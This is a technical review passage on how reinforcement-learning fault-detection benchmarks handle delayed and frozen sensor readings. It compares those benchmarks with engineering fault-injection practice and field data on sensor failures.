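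The share of faulty steps that the lander spent at rest affects how to read the scores. If it was half, a detector that caught all the other faulty steps would have an AUROC of about 0.75. The AUROC would be lower still if a resting lander is easier to predict than a flying one, because clean flight steps would then get higher anomaly scores than faulty steps at rest. PEDM's 0.733 could therefore be almost the best possible result or a mediocre one. A separate score for the steps where the delay changed the reading would show which it is.

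### Why delay failed the severity check on four bodies

The November study included a fault in an environment only if the readings changed more as the fault's severity increased. Delay met this condition in LunarLander and Breakout. In Acrobot, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, the readings changed significantly less at some higher severities, so Mittag and colleagues excluded delay there. Their study therefore has no detection results for delayed readings on any MuJoCo robot.

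Repeating gaits are a possible cause, although this is an inference and not a finding of the study. If a joint moves as a sine wave with amplitude 1 and a period of $N$ steps, a delay of $k$ steps changes its reading by a root-mean-square amount of

$$\sqrt{2}\;\Big|\sin\frac{\pi k}{N}\Big|$$

The change is largest when the delay is half a period. It shrinks as the delay gets longer, and with a delay of a full period the old reading is identical to the current one.

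| Period of the movement | Delay 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 40 steps | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 12 steps | 0.71 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| 8 steps | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

With delays of up to ten steps, the effect reverses for any movement that repeats in fewer than 20 steps. In HalfCheetah, 20 steps last one second, so a robot that takes more than one stride per second would fail the check. Acrobot also fits, because with Gymnasium's constants its two links, hanging straight down, would swing back and forth about once every 15 steps. Humanoid fits less well, because its steps last only 0.015 seconds, so its gait would have to repeat more than three times a second.

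The lander mostly descends towards its pad, so an older reading is usually further from the current one, which would explain why delay passed there.

Excluding these cases keeps the severity scale meaningful, but a test of delay doesn't need one. Researchers could report a score for each delay length. On a robot with a regular gait, those scores might show that a detector works at a delay of four steps but fails at eight, where both the readings and the actions line up again.

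### If the agent acted on the late readings

Under live injection, the agent would pick its action from the late reading, $a_t = \pi(s_{t-k})$, and the body would move differently.

One simple CartPole policy pushes right when $\theta + 0.5\,\omega$ is positive and left otherwise. With healthy sensors and a nearly upright pole, it alternates between left and right, and the angular velocity stays within about ±0.2. With a live delay of three steps, the approximate equations of motion give a steady wobble. The policy reacts to each tilt too late and soon pushes seven times in one direction, then seven times in the other. The pole swings by up to 2.4 degrees, and its angular velocity reaches about ±1.0. With a delay of nine steps, the pole passes the 12-degree limit 22 steps after the delay begins.

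The wobble changes which detectors work:

- A range check on the angular velocity finds nothing when the delay is injected into the record. With the live three-step delay, about 70% of the readings lie outside the clean range, which gives an AUROC of roughly 0.86.
- PEDM loses some of its signal. The alternating pushes of the clean run disagree with those from three steps earlier at every step, whereas the pushes in the wobble disagree at only three steps out of seven.
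- A model without actions gains one. It has learned how the cart moves when the agent reacts to the current reading, and the agent no longer does that.

The score of 0.517 for ACTI without actions was measured on edited records, and therefore doesn't show that such a detector would miss a delay on a working robot. By the time a robot wobbles, though, the delay has already done damage, and a delay too short to cause a wobble might be as hard to detect on the robot as in the edited records.

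Most of the live experiments with late readings measured reward. In tests by Lee and colleagues, ordinary SAC trained with delays of up to five steps did no better than random actions on HalfCheetah. This suggests that the robot moved very differently, which should help a detector, but the experiment didn't include one. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, ran a monitor alongside live HalfCheetah agents, but the disturbances they name are forces, gravity, and noise on readings or actions, not late readings.

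A short delay can also do little harm if the agent trains with it. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to swing up and balance a pendulum while every reading came from the previous step. In all three runs, the reward rose enough to pass a preset threshold. Only one run ended more than three standard deviations from the average of fault-free runs. Someone watching the learning curves would probably have missed the fault.

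### Frozen sensors without a score of their own

The 2026 benchmark has a "stuck actuator" fault, in which a motor keeps repeating an old command, but no equivalent fault for sensors. The July AUROC of 0.919 on stuck actuators isn't evidence that the detector would catch a frozen sensor, because that detector responds to unusual positions and speeds. A stuck motor changes where the lander goes, while a frozen sensor injected into the record would leave the lander's path unchanged.

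Other researchers have frozen sensors during live runs, mostly to study the agent. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) fixes the shoulder sensor of a simulated robot arm at −1.5 radians, which makes the arm take longer to reach its goal, and studies how agents adapt. Raffin and colleagues held one sensor of their running robots at zero or five and measured how much reward the robots lost.

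Both tests use a preset constant, so the reading jumps when the fault begins unless the shoulder is already near −1.5 radians. This makes the fault easier to detect than a true freeze, in which the sensor sticks at its last value and the reading does not jump.

*When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* comes closest to a detection result, since it included stuck sensors among the faults it tested on four-legged robots. However, its 71% alarm rate on the Go2 robot also covers offsets, drift, dropouts and spikes, so the rate for stuck sensors alone could be much higher or lower.

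### Timestamps and repeated values

An engineer might catch these faults without a learned detector. If the sensor attaches the time of measurement to each reading, the receiving program can raise an alarm when a reading is older than a set limit. This catches any delay longer than the limit, whatever the values are and whether or not the body is moving. It also catches a freeze if the timestamp freezes along with the value. The detectors in the 2026 tests receive no measurement times, so none of them could use this check.

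An age check fails if the timestamp is wrong. Some software timestamps a reading when sending or receiving it, which hides any earlier delay. Two clocks that drift apart can also make a late reading look current or a current one look late. An age check would also accept every reading from PX4's "stuck" position sensor, because the timestamps are fresh.

The usual check for a frozen value is to count how often a channel repeats the same number exactly. MuJoCo readings have so many decimal places that a moving joint almost never repeats one, so two identical values in a row would be enough to raise an alarm. The same rule would detect the frozen position in CartPole as soon as the cart is moving, while a one-step prediction can hardly detect it.

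The same idea would work for the injected delay. Because the injector jumps back by $k$ steps, the first $k$ faulty readings are exact copies of the last $k$ healthy ones. A program that compared each new reading with the previous ten would find a copy as soon as the fault began. If messages arrived late and the last value were held in the meantime, the copies would be consecutive repeats of that value. In either case the repeats last only $k$ steps, so a program that started checking after that would find none.

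Healthy readings can repeat too. LunarLander's leg flags stay at zero throughout the flight, and a resting lander repeats all eight values. A coarse sensor also gives repeated values when the body moves slowly. If a joint turns 0.0002 radians per step and the sensor resolves 0.001, each value appears about five times in a row, so the limit on repeats has to be higher than five.

Frozen readings are easier to detect on real sensors, because noise makes healthy readings vary even when nothing moves. Suppose the noise spreads the readings of a motionless joint evenly over five neighbouring values. The chance that ten readings in a row are identical is then $(1/5)^9$, or about one in two million. At 50 readings per second, that still causes roughly two false alarms a day, but requiring 12 identical readings cuts this to about one every two weeks. A filter between the sensor and the agent can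 hide a stuck value from this check by blending it with other data, so that the result keeps changing.

If the body is moving and the timestamps are unreliable, a program can estimate the delay from the actions. In CartPole, each change in the cart's velocity shows which way the agent pushed. The program can compare ten of these changes with the pushes from the same steps, one step earlier, two steps earlier, and so on. If the pushes were random coin flips, a wrong delay would match all ten only once in 1,024 cases. The method fails if the agent strictly alternates between left and right, because all even delays then match equally well.

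Another option is to record the readings at both ends of the connection and compare them. Gou and Lu tested this during training with what they call a step ledger, in which one program records what the simulator sends and another records what the learning program receives. They injected 21 to 23 kinds of fault into each of three tasks. These included stale readings, which they point out would pass a range check. The comparison found the first wrong value in all 585 faulty runs and raised no false alarms in 27 fault-free runs per task. It added about 3% to the training time on the pendulum.

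The ledger can reveal only faults that occur between the two recordings. If the sensor itself is stuck, both recordings contain the same wrong number. Gou and Lu note the same limit for robots that can be accessed only through their own software, because the first recording can't be any closer to the sensor than that software allows. They also compared the two recordings only after each run ended, which is too late to stop a robot from falling.

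## What the agent benchmarks took from engineering and what they left out

Most of the faults in the agent benchmarks also appear in the engineering catalogue, but no benchmark covers all of it. The table adds spikes (single wild readings) to the catalogue and compares it with four benchmarks: the 2020 suite by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the 2021 benchmark by Danesh and Fern, the 2024 test by Nasvytis and colleagues, and the July 2026 release by Mittag and colleagues.

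| Engineering fault | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | no | only as the mean of the noise, on two bodies | no | only with a gain error |
| Drift | no | only as growing noise | no | no |
| Gain error | no | yes | no | only with an offset |
| Excess noise | yes | yes | yes, correlated over time | yes |
| Spike | only to zero | no | no | only to zero |
| Stuck in range (frozen) | yes, temporary | no | no | no |
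| Stuck at an extreme | no | no | no | no |
| Loss of signal, read as zero | yes, temporary | yes, permanent | no | yes, at random steps |
| Delay | yes | no | no | yes |

Only the 2020 suite freezes sensors, and it ran no detector, so none of the three benchmarks that test detectors measures whether they can detect a frozen sensor. The fault names can make such gaps easy to miss. In the July 2026 release, for example, "gradual drift" is a dynamics change that scales up the body's movements over 200 steps to imitate wear such as a stiffening joint.

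The missing faults would be easy to add. Mittag and colleagues' framework accepts new faults as small functions that receive a stored run, a start step and an optional end step, called `offset_step`. If the readings are in an array with one row per time step and one column per channel, three lines are enough to freeze channel `i`:

```
end = len(readings) if offset_step is None else offset_step
readings[onset_step:end, i] = readings[onset_step - 1, i]
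labels[onset_step:end] = 1
```

For a constant offset of size `b`, the middle line becomes `readings[onset_step:end, i] += b`. The framework also stores each step's next reading separately, so the function would have to change that copy too.

### Documented borrowing and resemblance

The cumulative-sum alarm comes from outside reinforcement learning. All three detection benchmarks cite Page's 1954 paper on industrial inspection. Mittag and colleagues also cite a 1993 textbook on detecting abrupt changes. Nasvytis and colleagues cite Abraham Wald's 1945 work on sequential tests and take their correlated noise from a time-series textbook. They also thank a colleague for an overview of detection methods in econometrics and statistics.

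The fault lists have no such documented source in engineering. None of the 27 works cited by Danesh and Fern or the 29 cited in the July 2026 paper is about fault injection. Danesh and Fern do cite two surveys of robust control, but as examples of a different approach, in which engineers design a controller to tolerate certain changes.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say their list of obstacles comes from their own and their collaborators' experience applying reinforcement learning to real systems, where they report that sensors frequently stick or drop out. They compare their list with Hester and Stone's 2013 list for robots, which included sensor delays but not noisy or stuck sensors.

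The researchers may have borrowed from engineering without citing it, since anyone who works with hardware knows about dropouts and drift. But Danesh and Fern use "drift" for growing noise, while engineers use it for a growing offset. Someone working from an engineering catalogue would probably have kept the usual meaning. There are also only a few simple ways to corrupt a number (add to it, multiply it, replace it or send it late), so two groups could easily arrive at similar lists independently.

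The benchmark papers cite image classification as their model. Danesh and Fern credit shared benchmarks with much of the rapid progress in detecting unfamiliar images, and wanted to enable similar progress for agents. Mittag and colleagues discuss the same image benchmarks and use one of their common measures, the false-positive rate at a threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies. This precedent probably explains why the agent benchmarks rank detectors by AUROC, whereas engineers estimate how many faults an alarm will catch in service.

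### Compared with an engineering campaign

An engineering fault-injection campaign specifies the faults, the activations (the inputs that decide whether a fault has any effect), the readouts and the measures. Engineers ideally draw the faults from those the system will meet in service, but the agent benchmarks give every kind of fault the same number of runs, 1,000 in 2021 and 20 in July 2026.

All three detection benchmarks inject one kind of fault per run and leave it on until the end. The fault starts at a random time in the 2021 and 2024 benchmarks and at a fixed time in the July 2026 one. By contrast, the 2020 suite includes combined faults, and its stuck and dropped sensors recover. The 2020 and 2024 papers base severity on lost reward, while the 2021 paper bases it on pilot tests with the trained agents. The July 2026 paper leaves its main severities to a configuration file and doesn't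 explain the choice. None of the four papers bases severity on records of how sensors fail.

If the faulty sensor never recovers, a benchmark can't test whether an alarm stops when it should. Suppose a fault raises the average residual from 0 to 1 for 100 steps, and a cumulative-sum detector subtracts an allowance of 0.5 at each step and raises an alarm above a threshold of 4. The sum climbs to about 50. After the sensor recovers, the sum falls by 0.5 per step, so the alarm stays on for about another 92 steps unless the program resets it. Mittag and colleagues' framework could test this because its faults can have an end step, but their published experiments don't use one.

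An engineer would separate dormant faults from missed ones, but the benchmarks label every step after the onset as faulty, even if the fault hasn't changed the reading. Injecting faults into recorded data also makes it impossible to see whether the agent would have crashed.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of detectors. Over all nine faults in July 2026, including the dynamics changes, PEDM had the highest average AUROC (0.874) but was the slowest to raise an alarm, taking 271.9 of a possible 334 steps. The time-series detector had the second-highest AUROC (0.839) and was the fastest, taking 49.2 steps. Part of the difference in alarm time comes from PEDM's stricter alarm threshold.

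An average delay doesn't show coverage, the share of faults an alarm catches within a given time. An average of 167 steps could come from a detector that catches half the faults immediately and misses the rest, or from one that catches every fault 167 steps late. Coverage within ten steps would be 50% for the first detector and zero for the second.

Twenty runs per fault are also too few to establish high coverage. A detector that catches 86% of faults has about a 5% chance of catching all 20. With 1,000 runs, as in 2021, a perfect result would rule out coverage below about 99.7% at the same confidence level.

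The agent benchmarks use AUROC, which is in one respect a stricter measure than coverage. An alarm that is always on has 100% coverage but an AUROC of only 0.5, because it gives clean and faulty steps the same score.

### Why the researchers kept the tests simple

Mittag and colleagues corrupt stored runs so that every detector receives the same data. They argue that if the agent reacted to a fault, differences in the scores could come from its behaviour. The faults start at a fixed point, so every run has a substantial healthy phase and a long faulty one. Fixed random seeds make the results repeatable.

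Danesh and Fern avoid faults that immediately crash the agent because their main goal is to detect a problem before a disaster. Nasvytis and colleagues vary the onset and the starting state so that the results don't depend on one particular moment.

These are good reasons to compare detectors under controlled conditions, but they don't justify using the scores to estimate how many faults a detector would catch on a real robot. Such an estimate would require a realistic mix of faults, including those that crash the agent quickly.

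### How often real sensors fail

Field data on sensor faults exist, though not for robots. *Sensor Faults* (Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, 2010) examined readings from four networks of stationary environmental sensors for spikes, long stretches of noise, and constant values far above or below the normal range.

| Network | Spikes | Noisy or constant readings | Missing readings |
|---|---|---|---|
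| SensorScope: 64 weather stations, six months | about 0.01% of readings | none found | not reported |
| Intel lab: 54 indoor nodes, about five weeks | 6 in total | close to 20% of readings | about 50% |
| Great Duck Island: 15 outdoor nodes, three months | up to about 0.05% | about 100 readings at each of two nodes | over 10% on at least 56 days at each node |
| Lake Fulmor: nine buoys, about a day | not reported | four buoys, up to 35% of a buoy's readings | not reported |

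The paper doesn't name the network behind its figure of nearly 20%, but only the Intel lab's fits. The SensorScope figure is approximate because nobody knew the true temperatures and the researchers identified faults by eye and with simple rules.

Missing readings were by far the most common problem where Sharma and colleagues report them. The benchmarks imitate them with zeros, but an agent's software might instead repeat the last value, which would produce a frozen reading. None of the four benchmarks includes "stuck at an extreme" faults, which correspond to constant readings far outside the normal range. This omission matters less because a range check catches such readings.

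Spikes were frequent at the weather stations but affected only 0.01% of readings. At one reading every 30 seconds, that is about one spike per station every three and a half days. Faults are far more common in the benchmarks. In July 2026, 67% of the steps in each faulty run were faulty. If a detector flagged every faulty reading and 5% of the clean ones, 98% of the flagged steps in such a run would be faulty, compared with only 0.2% of the flagged readings at the weather stations.

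Real faults also have physical causes, and one cause can produce several faults. On the lake, a faulty circuit board made one sensor report four to five times the true chlorophyll concentration. In the Intel lab, all the nodes ran out of battery power at about the same time, which produced both noisy and constant readings across the network. One detection method estimated each sensor's reading from its neighbours and assumed that their faults were unrelated, so the researchers couldn't use it there. Benchmarks that inject one kind of fault at a time don't simulate a cause, such as a failing battery, that produces several kinds.

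These figures can't simply replace the benchmark mix, because a weather station has no moving joints and the sensors were cheap devices from the 2000s. The study also didn't count offsets, gain errors or drift, so their absence from the table isn't evidence that they are rare. These calibration errors can affect every reading in a deployment and still leave a normal daily pattern, and Sharma and colleagues call detecting them without the true values an open problem.

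The study tested its detectors on both injected and real faults, a check that the agent benchmarks lack. A model that predicted one reading ahead worked better on injected spikes than one that predicted further ahead, and the same was true of real spikes at the weather stations, so injection gave the right ranking in this case. On the real spikes, the one-step model caught 96.7% and wrongly flagged 0.02% of all readings, compared with 76.7% and 3% for a forecast one hour ahead.

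Longer forecasts were better at detecting long faults. In the Intel lab, forecasting 24 hours ahead caught more faulty readings than any other forecast length, but still missed two thirds of them. It caught 90% of the faulty readings from the first day of the faults. After that, the model was forecasting from faulty readings, much as a one-step model in CartPole does immediately after a fault begins.

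### A robot test closer to engineering practice

*When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* is closer to an engineering campaign than the four benchmarks are. It includes more of the faults in the engineering catalogue, the robot acts on the corrupted readings, and the 71% alarm rate on the four-legged Go2 measures coverage.

The monitor raised no false alarms in 64 fault-free episodes, which is encouraging, but a monitor that raises one in 4.6% of episodes would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. At that rate, 1,000 fault-free episodes would produce about 46 false alarms.

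The combined 71% would predict performance in service only if the mix of faults matched the mix the robot will encounter. With separate rates for each fault, an operator could weight them by how often each fault occurs on their robot. If a monitor caught 90% of dropouts and 30% of stuck sensors, for example, its coverage would be 84% on a robot where nine faults in ten are dropouts, and 36% where nine in ten are stuck sensors.
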